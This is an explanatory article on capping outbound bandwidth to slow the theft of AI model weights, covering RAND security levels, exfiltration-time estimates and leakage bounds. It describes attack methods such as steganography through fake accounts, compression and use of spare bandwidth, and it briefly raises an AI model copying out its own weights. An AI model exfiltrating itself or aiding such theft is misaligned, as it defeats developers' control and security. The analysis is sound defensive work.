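# Limiting outbound bandwidth to prevent the theft of AI model weights

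## Why the size of model weights matters for security

Limiting outbound bandwidth is a way to protect an AI model from theft. The operator of the model's data centre caps the number of bytes that may leave it in a given time. The method relies on the difference in size between a large language model, which can fill terabytes, and the text it sends to any one user, which fills a few kilobytes. Ordinary answers therefore fit under the cap, while copying the model out is either impossible or takes weeks or months.

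Thieves want a model's weights because they can then run the model without paying to train it. A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that function that training adjusts. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, counts every learnable number in the model as a weight. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which a model handles text) to run a finished model.

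Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that an attacker who gets the whole file has the whole neural network. The stolen copy also runs without the monitoring and usage rules that the developer applies to its own service.

### What leaves the data centre when someone asks a question

A token is about four characters of English, and RAND's rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words. An inference server is a machine that holds the weights and computes responses to users.

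Suppose a user sends a 300-word question to a model in a data centre. The question is about 400 tokens, or 1,600 bytes of plain text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes what happens next. The server first runs the whole prompt through the model in one parallel pass, called prefill. It then produces the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. For each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a pseudorandom number picks one token. The server appends that token to the text and repeats the process. If the answer is 600 words long, the server sends about 800 tokens, or 3,200 bytes, back to the user.

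Those 3,200 bytes are nearly all the data that has to leave the boundary. The user already has the prompt, so it does not need to be sent back. The scores can stay inside, as can any intermediate reasoning that the product does not display. The weights are used to produce every token but never have to leave. Data leaving the boundary is called egress, and besides answers it includes some packet headers, logs and administrators' sessions. Images, audio and video take up far more space than text, but a terabyte holds the text of roughly 310 million answers like the one above.

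Storage is measured in bytes and network speed in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. In decimal units, a kilobyte (KB) is a thousand bytes, a megabyte (MB) a million, a gigabyte (GB) a billion and a terabyte (TB) a trillion. A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB. A connection of one gigabit per second can move 10.8 TB in a day, enough to copy a 1 TB model in a little over two hours. At one megabit per second, copying the same model would take 93 days.

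### Secrets that fit in one message

Most of what security teams guard is small. RAND gives 400 KB of output per hour as an example limit for a server on which researchers run their own code against the weights. The illustrative sizes below show how much difference size makes under that limit.

| What the thief wants | Size | Time to send it at 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.3 seconds |
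| An email | 10 KB | 90 seconds |
| A body of source code | 50 MB | 5 days |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 285 years |

Limiting outbound bandwidth does not prevent the theft of a password, a key or an email, because any limit that lets a service answer its customers also lets through data as small as a 32-byte key.

Some of an AI developer's most valuable secrets are small enough to steal without transferring much data. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques and know-how behind AI progress lack any natural "size defense", and that some of the most important ones could leak in an overheard phone call. RAND had already remarked that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, and leave with it.

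A bandwidth limit helps protect model weights but very little else, because small secrets can leak even through a very slow channel. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested attacks that hide stolen data in a model's choice of words, some of them at only a few hundredths of a bit per token. They concluded that such low rates could hold back bulk theft of weights but would not protect small secrets. At 0.02 bits per token, stealing the encryption key in the table takes 12,800 tokens, or sixteen answers of the length described earlier, while stealing the terabyte of weights takes 400 trillion tokens.

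### The thief assumed

The analysis assumes that an attacker already controls the inference servers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions most explicitly. The attacker has broken into the model server and can read the weights unencrypted. How the break-in happened is out of scope. The attacker has nobody in the building who could carry the weights out on a USB drive, so the weights must go out over the network.

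The defender in this set-up inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only what looks like a normal response. To get around this, the attacker opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. Hiding data in ordinary-looking messages is called steganography.

Limiting outbound bandwidth also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that the attacker controls the servers but not the equipment that counts and limits the outgoing bytes. If the same break-in gave control of both, the limit would be useless.

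One reason to assume the attacker has already compromised the servers is that break-ins are hard to rule out. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and advised anyone defending against serious criminals or insiders to assume that attackers have unexpected access. The other reason is that limiting outbound data is one of the few measures that could still work after the servers are compromised. Ryan Greenblatt gave this as the measure's main appeal in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which proposed it in detail.

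The intruder could also be an AI model trying to copy itself out. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) class this as a form of insider threat in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from a non-profit task force, and expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states. The time needed to copy the weights out under a bandwidth limit is calculated the same way in both cases.

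Disconnecting the servers from the internet would be simpler than limiting their bandwidth, and may be possible for a model that does only internal work. But a model that serves the public has to be online. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that the server's owner can monitor and slow the channel that returns tokens to clients, but cannot close it.

### Exfiltration time

Exfiltration time is the time a thief needs to move a usable copy of the weights across the boundary. In its simplest form:

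**exfiltration time in days = bytes needed / bytes per day available to the thief**

Brown and colleagues break both halves into parts:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

In the numerator, M is the size of the model and c is its compressed size divided by its original size. In the denominator, E is the data sent to each user per day, N is the number of user accounts the thief controls, and s is the fraction of those accounts' output that can carry hidden data.

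A thief who can compress a 2 TB model to a quarter of its size has to move 500 GB. If the service sends out 1,000 GB a day and the thief can use 1% of that, or 10 GB, the theft takes 50 days. Compressing the model to a tenth of its size would reduce this to 20 days. If the operator halves the traffic the thief can use, the theft takes twice as long. The time is directly or inversely proportional to each of these quantities, so a tenfold error in any one makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

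Rinberg and colleagues give a similar example with a 1 TB model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day. The theft takes about one day if the thief can use all the traffic, and more than 200 days if checks on the output cut the usable part below 0.5%. They write the traffic as "1000Gb", which strictly means gigabits, but their result is correct only in gigabytes. In gigabits, the theft would take eight days even with all the traffic.

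An attacker needs to steal only the smallest copy worth having, which may be much smaller than the file on the server. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. RAND was less sure, because many models divide their weights among specialised sub-networks, and it warned that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It advised defenders to set limits as if the weights were no more than a tenth of their size in memory.

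The bytes per day available to the thief cannot exceed the data centre's daily outbound traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) expresses this limit as a total, noting that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. How much less a real thief would take is harder to estimate. Later sections examine each term and the value of the resulting delay.

### Where the proposal came from

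Greenblatt published his proposal in February 2024. He did not claim to have invented the idea and expected that security specialists already knew it. His contribution was to argue that limiting outbound bandwidth might be feasible. He thought that the total output of a developer's best model, over its whole life, would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model's weights, and that compression could narrow the gap.

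Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could, fairly cheaply, force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security to get the weights. He gave about a 60% chance that serious effort on compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. These are considered guesses. He wrote that he was not a security expert, had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours thinking about the topic, and had published the post without expert review. He named the ratio of generated tokens to parameters as the main unknown, and the developers hold most of the data needed to determine it.

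RAND published an interim report on securing model weights in 2023 and the full version in May 2024. The full version drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should withstand. Limits on outgoing data first appear at SL3.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level should thwart | Example of a limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
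| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff may run any code on the weights if total output stays under 1% of the weights' size per year (one of several permitted arrangements) |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware holds all connections together to 5% of the weights' size per year |
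| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | At most 50 GB a month leaves a completely isolated network (specialised tamper-proof hardware is the alternative) |

For a 1 TB model, the SL4 limit allows only 50 GB of outbound data a year, and the service in Rinberg and colleagues' example sends twenty times that in a day. RAND said that setting the threshold properly needed more research. Its experts argued heatedly over rate limits, which some called an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use and others thought ineffective and ruinous for customers. RAND also warned that the approach might become untenable if much smaller models became dangerous, because the ratio of model size to outbound bandwidth would fall.

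Anthropic adopted a preliminary limit on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, its highest security level. A 2026 draft standard for SL5, by Thiergart and colleagues, includes a physical bandwidth limit around the machines that hold the weights, intended to prevent theft even if the other security measures fail. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to achieve SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

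## How many days of traffic a model's weights amount to

If the operator sets the cap at exactly what customers need and the thief uses all of it, the number of days needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the size of one day's output. Developers publish neither number for their best models, but they have disclosed enough to estimate both. The estimates below assume that both the weights and the answers are sent uncompressed.

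### The size of the weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists bandwidth controls first among its notable security measures and describes the model weights they protect as "multi-terabyte". Elon Musk has been more exact about his company xAI's models, giving 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4 and 6 trillion for Grok 5. Anyone can check the size of an open-weight model by downloading its files. One such model, Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters.

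The file size depends on how many bits the operator spends on each parameter.

| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 1.5 TB | 3 TB | 6 TB |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | 3 TB | 6 TB | 12 TB |

Operators often serve models at 8 or 4 bits per weight, because a smaller file needs fewer chips and moves through memory faster. A thief on the server copies whichever version is there. A range of 1 to 6 TB seems fair for the weights of the largest models, and the calculations below use 3 TB.

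### The size of a token

Inside the server, a token is a whole number that identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) entries needs 17 bits per token. Doubling the vocabulary adds one bit, so 17 bits, or about 2.1 bytes, is roughly right for most current models.

The same token takes about 4 bytes as English text, so converting tokens to text before they cross the boundary nearly doubles the traffic. A machine outside the boundary could do this just as well, because the conversion requires only the vocabulary list.

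Network overhead can matter far more than either figure. Every packet on an ordinary internet connection carries at least 40 bytes of addressing and sequencing information, and encryption adds about 22. Chat services stream answers as the model generates them, so a packet may contain very little text.

| What the server sends at once | Bytes on the wire | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 66 | 66 |
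| 10 tokens | 102 | 10.2 |
| A whole 800-token answer, in three packets | 3,386 | 4.2 |

Many services also wrap each fragment in a structured message, which can be longer than the fragment itself.

Greenblatt's proposal deals with this by sending a message only every ten tokens or so and bundling many users' answers together under short identification numbers. He assumed that the operator would write its own network protocol for this. He also thought overhead might be harmless if the operator could ensure that a thief couldn't put data in it, though he expected that to be somewhat harder than counting every bit sent.

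### Tokens per day

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. The Stack reported that the figure was above 15 billion by the end of March 2026. Google's API traffic has grown at a similar pace, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put the figure at about 22 billion for the quarter before that. Google's products together process more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*.

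These totals also count the prompts, attached documents and earlier conversation that models read, which far exceed what they write. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, suggests that output is about 10% of the total. Rinberg assumed half for the same marketplace but added that the true share was probably lower. He also gathered figures from about twenty colleagues in AI safety. Their chatbots and coding agents took in roughly twenty times as much data as they sent back, which makes output a little under 5% of the total.

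At 10%, the published totals work out as follows.

| Service | Tokens processed per day | Output tokens per day | Output as 17-bit numbers | Output as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2025 | 1 trillion | 0.1 trillion | 0.2 TB | 0.4 TB |
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.8 TB | 3.5 TB |
| OpenAI's API, March 2026 | 22 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 4.6 TB | 8.6 TB |
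| Google's APIs, third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 9.8 TB | 18 TB |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 105 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 22 TB | 42 TB |

OpenAI's rows leave out ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to The Stack. If each user received ten 800-token answers a week, ChatGPT would add about 4 TB of text a day.

This traffic is split among data centres. Developers do not publish how many sites hold a copy of their best model, but there must be several. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Google's 18 TB of daily API text came from ten sites, which is a guess, each site would send about 1.8 TB per day on average.

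### From eighty seconds to a day

Without a cap, a thief can use the whole connection. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 GB each second. At that rate, 1 TB leaves in 80 seconds and a 3 TB model in four minutes, which is too little time for anyone to investigate an alarm.

Under a cap of 1 TB a day, stealing the 1 TB model takes a full day. The cap allows an average rate of 93 megabits per second, about a thousandth of the link's capacity.

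Rinberg's calculation of this one-day figure for OpenAI contains an error. He started from OpenRouter's trillion tokens a day, took half of them as output, assumed that OpenAI produced four times as much, and allowed two bytes per token. But he put a trillion two-byte tokens at 500 GB, when they come to 2 TB. His assumptions give 4 TB a day, so the theft would take six hours.

His estimate of one day holds up better than the figures behind it. With an output share of 10% instead of half, the same calculation gives 0.8 TB a day. OpenAI's API was in fact handling nearly nine times OpenRouter's volume, which raises the figure to about 1.8 TB before counting ChatGPT. One day was therefore the right order of magnitude for OpenAI's API at the end of 2025. A year later, it is too long for a large developer's total output but about right for one site out of ten, since a 3 TB model equals 1.6 days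 of traffic at a site that sends 1.8 TB a day.

A thief may be able to take the weights using only the bandwidth that customers leave unused. This would avoid pushing out customers, whereas using the entire allowance would make all requests fail for a day, and someone would notice. Unused bandwidth exists because a cap on the rate has to leave room for the busiest hour. Suppose a site sends 1 TB on an average day and its busiest hour runs at twice the average rate. A fixed limit set for that hour lets 2 TB leave each day, of which customers use half. The thief can take a 1 TB model in a day from the unused half without delaying any answers. An operator can shrink this gap by also capping the daily total.

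The same calculation gives a much worse result for small sets of weights. Many organisations adapt an existing model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the original ones, usually with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For example, a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves this table unchanged and trains two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together the thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many.

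Rinberg considers a team that runs a public model on its own machines with a private adapter of 10 to 200 MB. Only the adapter is secret, since a thief can download the rest. His twenty colleagues received about 5 GB of output a week, or 0.7 GB a day. Under a cap at that level, a thief could send out the smallest adapter in 20 minutes and the largest in just under seven hours. To make the theft of a 100 MB adapter take 100 days, the team would have to cap its total output at 1 MB a day, or about 310 answers of 800 tokens, which is far too little for coding agents.

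### Which input matters most

With the number of sites and the protected model's share of the traffic included, the calculation is:

**days of traffic = (size of weights × sites) / (tokens per day × output share × bytes per token × model's share of traffic)**

A tenfold change in any input changes the result from 1.6 days to either 16 days or 4 hours. The inputs differ in how far each could plausibly be from its working value.

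| Input | Working value | Plausible range | Days of traffic across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 3 TB | 1 to 6 TB | 13 hours to 3.3 days |
| Tokens processed per day | 46 trillion | 22 to 105 trillion | 3.5 days to 17 hours |
| Output share | 10% | 5% to 50% | 3.3 days to 8 hours |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2.1 to 66 | 3.1 days to 2.4 hours |
| Sites | 10 | 1 to 100 | 4 hours to 16 days |
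| Protected model's share of the traffic | 100% | 10% to 100% | 16 days to 1.6 days |

The number of sites has the widest range but is the least dependable protection. Dividing the traffic among ten sites slows a thief who has broken into only one of them, but a thief inside all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each, which brings the time back down to four hours.

The next source of uncertainty is the number of bytes per token, which depends mostly on how the operator sends the text. If the operator streams each token in a separate packet and sizes the cap to fit, the cap will be sixteen times higher than plain text would need. Packaging the tokens more efficiently would remove most of this excess.

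The protected model's share of the traffic may be the most useful thing to change. Developers also sell cheaper models, which handle much of the work. Pichai encouraged companies to move 80% of their workloads from other frontier models to Google's faster and cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a developer's best model produced only a fifth of the output, its weights would amount to eight days of its own traffic. This works only if the best model has its own boundary, with a cap sized for it alone.

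Size matters less than one might expect because the estimates for the largest models lie within a factor of six. Traffic can grow faster than model size. Google's API volume grew about 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the parameter counts Musk gave only doubled from Grok 4 to Grok 5. Another year at those rates, with the same number of sites, would shorten 1.6 days to about 17 hours.

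### Why output and model size might grow together

Greenblatt had an argument for why traffic should not outgrow the weights indefinitely. It concerns a developer's best model and has two steps.

A developer divides its computing budget between training models and running them. If customers wanted vastly more tokens from the best model than it was trained on, the developer would do better to put more of that budget into training and sell them a better model. Greenblatt concluded that a model would process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer.

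The second step connects training tokens to parameters. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, named after a 2022 model from Google's DeepMind, training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget. A model with more parameters is then trained on proportionally more text and, by the first step, also processes proportionally more text in use.

A rough version of the sum shows how close the two quantities come. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running the model takes about two. Let N be the number of parameters, D the training tokens and T the tokens processed in use. If the developer spends equally on both, then

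6 × N × D = 2 × N × T, so T = 3D.

With D = 20N, the model processes 60 tokens per parameter over its life. If a tenth of them are output, it generates 6 tokens, or 24 bytes of text, per parameter. At 8-bit precision, each parameter takes one byte, so the lifetime output is 24 times the size of the weights. A model that served for a year would send out text equal in size to its weights about every 15 days.

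Greenblatt tested the idea on a hypothetical GPT-6. He assumed that GPT-4's weights compress to 1 TB and that each new generation uses 100 times more computing power, which under the Chinchilla rule means ten times more parameters. GPT-6's weights would therefore take up 100 TB, or 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. To estimate its output, he imagined it writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, a total of 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens.

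Comparing 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens with 10<sup>14</sup> bytes understates the difference, because a token takes up about 4 bytes as plain text. At that size the books fill 3,200 TB, or 32 times as much space as the weights. Greenblatt relied on compressing the output. At 1 bit per token the books would take up as much space as the weights, and at his optimistic 0.1 bits per token they would take up a tenth as much.

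He also estimated the number from real usage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Greenblatt guessed that GPT-4 produced a tenth of them, which makes about 2 trillion tokens in six months. If that grew tenfold per generation, it would reach 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens after two generations, a quarter of his library of books.

### How the argument has held up

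Greenblatt's guess about the volume of text no longer looks unreasonably high. If 10% of the tokens they processed were output, Google's products together took two and a half months in the spring of 2026 to generate the 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens he guessed. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted from Altman's keynote that OpenAI's API handled 200 million tokens a minute in 2023. By March 2026, it handled 75 times as many.

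The weights did not grow to the size Greenblatt projected. Musk's largest figure is 6 trillion parameters, or 6 TB at 8 bits per parameter, about a seventeenth of Greenblatt's 100 TB. Greenblatt's library of books holds as much data as more than 500 copies of a 6 TB model.

That comparison is unfair in one respect, because Google's total covers many models and the argument was about the best one. If a 3 TB model produced a tenth of the OpenAI API's output for six months at the March 2026 rate, it would send out 158 TB of text, equal in size to 53 copies of its weights. That is close to Greenblatt's figure of 32. If the model produced all of the API's output, the figure would be about 525. The argument therefore holds for a flagship model that produces a small share of the output, but not for one that produces most of it.

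Greenblatt has since called the strategy somewhat less compelling, because developers had turned towards smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion total parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 100 GB, which a site sending 1.8 TB a day sends in 80 minutes. He had foreseen part of the problem in his original proposal. A developer that expects heavy use can train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, paying more for training to get a model that is cheap to run. Such a model generates many more tokens per parameter.

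Reasoning models, of which o1-mini was an early example, write long private notes before they answer, and the developer need not send the notes to the user. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then an 800-token answer, and the developer sends only the answer, the user receives just 7% of the tokens generated. Greenblatt thought that, for this reason, o1 and its successor o3 probably used more computing power per token sent than the original GPT-4 did, even if they were smaller. A developer's published totals may well include reasoning tokens, so the 10% output share used above could be too high.

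The other development is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The computing power needed to run the model depends on the parameters in use, but a thief has to copy all of them. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so its file is about 31 times larger than that of a conventional model that needs the same computing power to run. Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is a huge amount for 32 billion parameters but only 15.5 tokens for each parameter stored. If its operators spent as much computing power on running it as on training it, it would write about 19 TB of text. That is 19 times the size of its weights at 8 bits, close to the ratio of 24 under the Chinchilla rule. Greenblatt's ratio still roughly holds for models of this kind, though for a reason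 he mentioned only in passing.

It is harder to estimate how many days of traffic from agents a model's weights amount to. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The median researcher at OpenAI generated over 50 times more output tokens in June 2026 than in November 2025.

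Yet agents read even more than they write, because the model rereads the whole history at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each time receiving 1,000 tokens from a tool and writing 200. It reads 1.5 million tokens in total and writes 10,000, so output is under 1% of the tokens processed. Growth in tokens processed can therefore greatly overstate growth in outbound data.

How much of an agent's output crosses the boundary also depends on where its tools run. If a coding agent runs on a customer's laptop, every command and file edit has to cross. If the tools run inside the boundary, only the result and whatever the agent sends to outside websites have to leave. Pichai said Google's agent Gemini Spark runs on virtual machines in Google's cloud. That keeps its traffic on Google's network, but it reduces the traffic counted against the cap only if those machines are inside the same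 boundary as the weights.

Agents also make very large individual accounts normal. OpenAI's top user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). At a 10% output share, that is 40 GB of text, most of the 50 GB a month that RAND allowed an entire isolated network at its highest security level. Pichai said that top companies process about a trillion tokens a day, which would be 400 GB of daily output at the same share. If one model produced all of it, one such customer would receive 3 TB every seven and a half days, as much data as a 3 TB model contains.

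Developers' own staff also add to the traffic. Pichai said that Google's internal use of AI developer tools exceeded 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. That use would add about 1.2 TB of outbound traffic a day if the output goes to employees' machines outside the boundary. Greenblatt suggested moving heavy internal use into a neighbouring data centre with similar safeguards. A thief could still copy the weights into that building, but would then have to get them out.

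Images, audio and video are the largest source of error in the estimate. A 1 MB image takes up as much space as 250,000 tokens of text. By May 2026, Google's Nano Banana models had generated more than 50 billion images, according to Pichai. At 1 MB each, spread evenly over a year, those images would total 137 TB a day, over three times the text output of all Google's products in the table above. Google had also put its invisible watermark on 60,000 years of audio in three years. At a modest 64 kilobits per second, that audio averages about 14 TB a day.

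A developer can keep this traffic away from its most valuable weights if separate models make the pictures, by putting a tight cap on the language model and a loose one on the image model. Google has begun to merge the two. Pichai introduced Gemini Omni as a model that will eventually produce any kind of output from any kind of input, starting with video. A ten-second clip at 5 megabits per second is 6 MB, the size of about 2,000 ordinary text answers, so a model that makes such clips needs a looser cap than one that only writes text.

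## What a cap proves about leakage

Dividing the size of the weights by the daily traffic gives the time a thief needs to copy the file unchanged. But a thief who controls the server can run any program on the weights and send the output instead. A short proof shows that a cap also limits what this thief can learn, whatever program they run. It is much harder to say how much protection the proof guarantees for a language model, because that depends on a number nobody knows how to calculate.

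### Why a model service cannot keep its weights perfectly secret

The strictest requirement for a server is that its output reveal nothing about the secret it holds. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave requirements of this kind their standard form, called noninterference. It describes a computer system as a machine with users, commands, internal states and outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees. This means that if the first group's uses of those commands are deleted from any sequence and the machine is run again, the second group must see the same output as before.

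*Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) gives a later, simpler version that deals with secret data instead of secret commands. If M(h) is the output of a program M when the secret is h, the program is noninterfering when M(h) = M(h′) for all possible secrets h and h′.

Now let h be the weights. A model server would satisfy the definition only if its answers stayed the same when the operator replaced the weights with any others, even random numbers. Useful answers depend on the weights, so no useful model service can satisfy the definition.

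Plenty of ordinary software also fails noninterference. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of a password checker, which has to reject a wrong password and so reveals that the right one is something else. An election has the same problem, since it keeps each vote secret but publishes the tally. Goguen and Meseguer set aside from the start the problem that people can infer forbidden information from information they may legitimately have. That is the problem that matters here, because a customer may legitimately have a language model's answers.

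Noninterference is still useful inside a data centre, for instance as a requirement that one customer's prompts have no effect on what another customer sees. Even there, the exact definition matters. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the noninterference specifications of a range of formally verified systems, whose designers had proved mathematically that the software meets its specification. The specifications differed, often in small ways that made it harder to tell what the proofs meant for security.

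### Guessing a 20-bit secret

If some leakage is unavoidable, a defender can still measure it with methods from quantitative information flow. Smith proposed the measure that suits a cap best, which is based on how likely an attacker is to guess the whole secret in one try.

Suppose a secret 20-bit number is equally likely to be any of 1,048,576 values. An attacker who has seen nothing has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of guessing it. If a program that knows the secret sends the attacker 8 bits, there are 256 possible messages, and the attacker can do no better than choose one guess for each. The attacker's guess will therefore be one of at most 256 numbers, and it will be wrong if the secret is any other number. This limits the attacker's chance to at most 256 in 1,048,576, or 1 in 4,096.

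A simple program reaches this limit by sending the first 8 bits of the secret and leaving the attacker to guess the other 12, which works one time in 4,096. No program can do better. If a one in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of guessing the secret counts as n bits of uncertainty, the attacker starts with 20 bits, learns 8 and has 12 left.

Earlier researchers mostly measured leakage by Shannon entropy, which averages the uncertainty over all cases. Smith showed that this average can be badly misleading. In one version of his example, the secret has 16 bits. The first program sends the entire secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise sends the number 1. The second always sends the last 3 bits. The second looks worse by Shannon's measure, because it leaks 3 bits and the first leaks about 2.2. But an attacker watching the first program has a 1 in 8 chance of learning the whole secret, while an attacker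 watching the second has only a 1 in 8,192 chance of guessing it. Similarly, a server that sent out an entire model on one day in eight and nothing on the others would leak an average of only an eighth of the weights per day, even though a thief could get the whole model in a single day.

### The general bound

A transcript is everything an outside observer can see of the server's output. If exactly N bits leave, there are 2<sup>N</sup> possible transcripts. The claim is that seeing one multiplies the thief's chance of success by at most 2<sup>N</sup>.

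To prove it, imagine a second thief with the same knowledge and equipment as the first but no access to the server. The second thief tosses a coin N times, pretends that the result is the server's output, and then does whatever the first thief would have done with it. The tosses match the real output one time in 2<sup>N</sup>. Whenever they match, the second thief succeeds if the first does. So the second thief's chance is at least the first thief's chance divided by 2<sup>N</sup>, which is the same as

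**chance of success with N bits ≤ 2<sup>N</sup> × chance of success with none**

Smith's own formula gives the same bound. For each possible output, it multiplies the prior probability of the secret that the attacker would guess by the chance that this secret produces that output. The sum of these products over all outputs is the attacker's chance of success. There are 2<sup>N</sup> products, and none can exceed the prior probability of the likeliest secret, so the chance of success is at most 2<sup>N</sup> times that probability.

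The argument holds however the server works, even if the thief wrote its software and has unlimited computing power. It also holds if some values of the secret are more likely than others, because leakage on this measure is greatest when all values are equally likely. Yasuoka and Terauchi credit this result to several researchers, including Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi in *Quantitative notions of leakage for one-try attacks*. A thief who can check guesses gets more than one try, but m tries multiply the chance of guessing correctly by at most m, so a million tries are worth only about 20 extra bits.

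If the server may send fewer than N bits, it can leak slightly more than N bits, because the choice of where to stop also carries information. For example, there are 511 messages of 8 bits or fewer, compared with 256 of exactly 8, so the option to stop early adds just under one bit in total.

Leakage adds up over several days. If N bits leave each day, there are 2<sup>30N</sup> possible transcripts after 30 days. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012) gives bounds for combinations of this sort, including those in which later steps depend on earlier results.

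If a model were a 1 TB file of truly random numbers, it would contain 8 trillion bits. Leaking 10 GB could raise a thief's chance of guessing the file by a factor of up to 2<sup>80,000,000,000</sup>, but that chance would still be at most one in 2<sup>7,920,000,000,000</sup>, because the thief would have to guess the other 99% of the file. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so after a 32-byte leak the bound no longer rules out the thief knowing the whole key.

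### Prompts chosen by the thief

A cap on outbound data doesn't restrict the prompts that a thief posing as a customer can send, and the choice of prompts can greatly affect how much the answers reveal. Smith compares asking whether a secret equals a certain number, as a password checker does, with asking whether it is larger than that number. Each question gets a one-bit answer. For a 20-bit secret, twenty questions of the first kind test only twenty numbers, so the attacker's chance of finding the secret, including one final guess, is 21 in 1,048,576, or about one in 50,000. Twenty questions of the second kind are certain to find it, because each answer halves the remaining range.

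The bound holds in both cases, because twenty one-bit answers make 2<sup>20</sup> possible transcripts whatever the questions were. The prompts don't add to the count, because the thief writes them and each one is determined by the thief's plan and the answers received so far. In the coin-tossing proof, the second thief asks the same questions and tosses a coin for each reply.

*Intrusion-Resilience Via the Bounded-Storage Model* (Dziembowski, 2006) makes a similar point about viruses that steal cryptographic keys. The virus may compute any function of the victim's data, as long as the output is short enough. Dziembowski saw no need to treat a virus that exchanges messages with its owner as a separate case, because the owner can write a complete description of their own state into the virus. The virus can then work through the whole exchange on the victim's machine before it sends anything.

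Incoming data may also reduce how much a thief needs to send out. The thief can upload compression software or a whole public model to the server, then send out only what the receiving end lacks. The bound on outgoing bits still holds.

### Timing counts too

The number of transcripts must account for every difference the observer can detect, including when a message arrives. If the server could have sent a message at either of two distinguishable times, the message carries one more bit than its contents do. Smith lists running time and power consumption among the observations that can reveal a cryptographic key.

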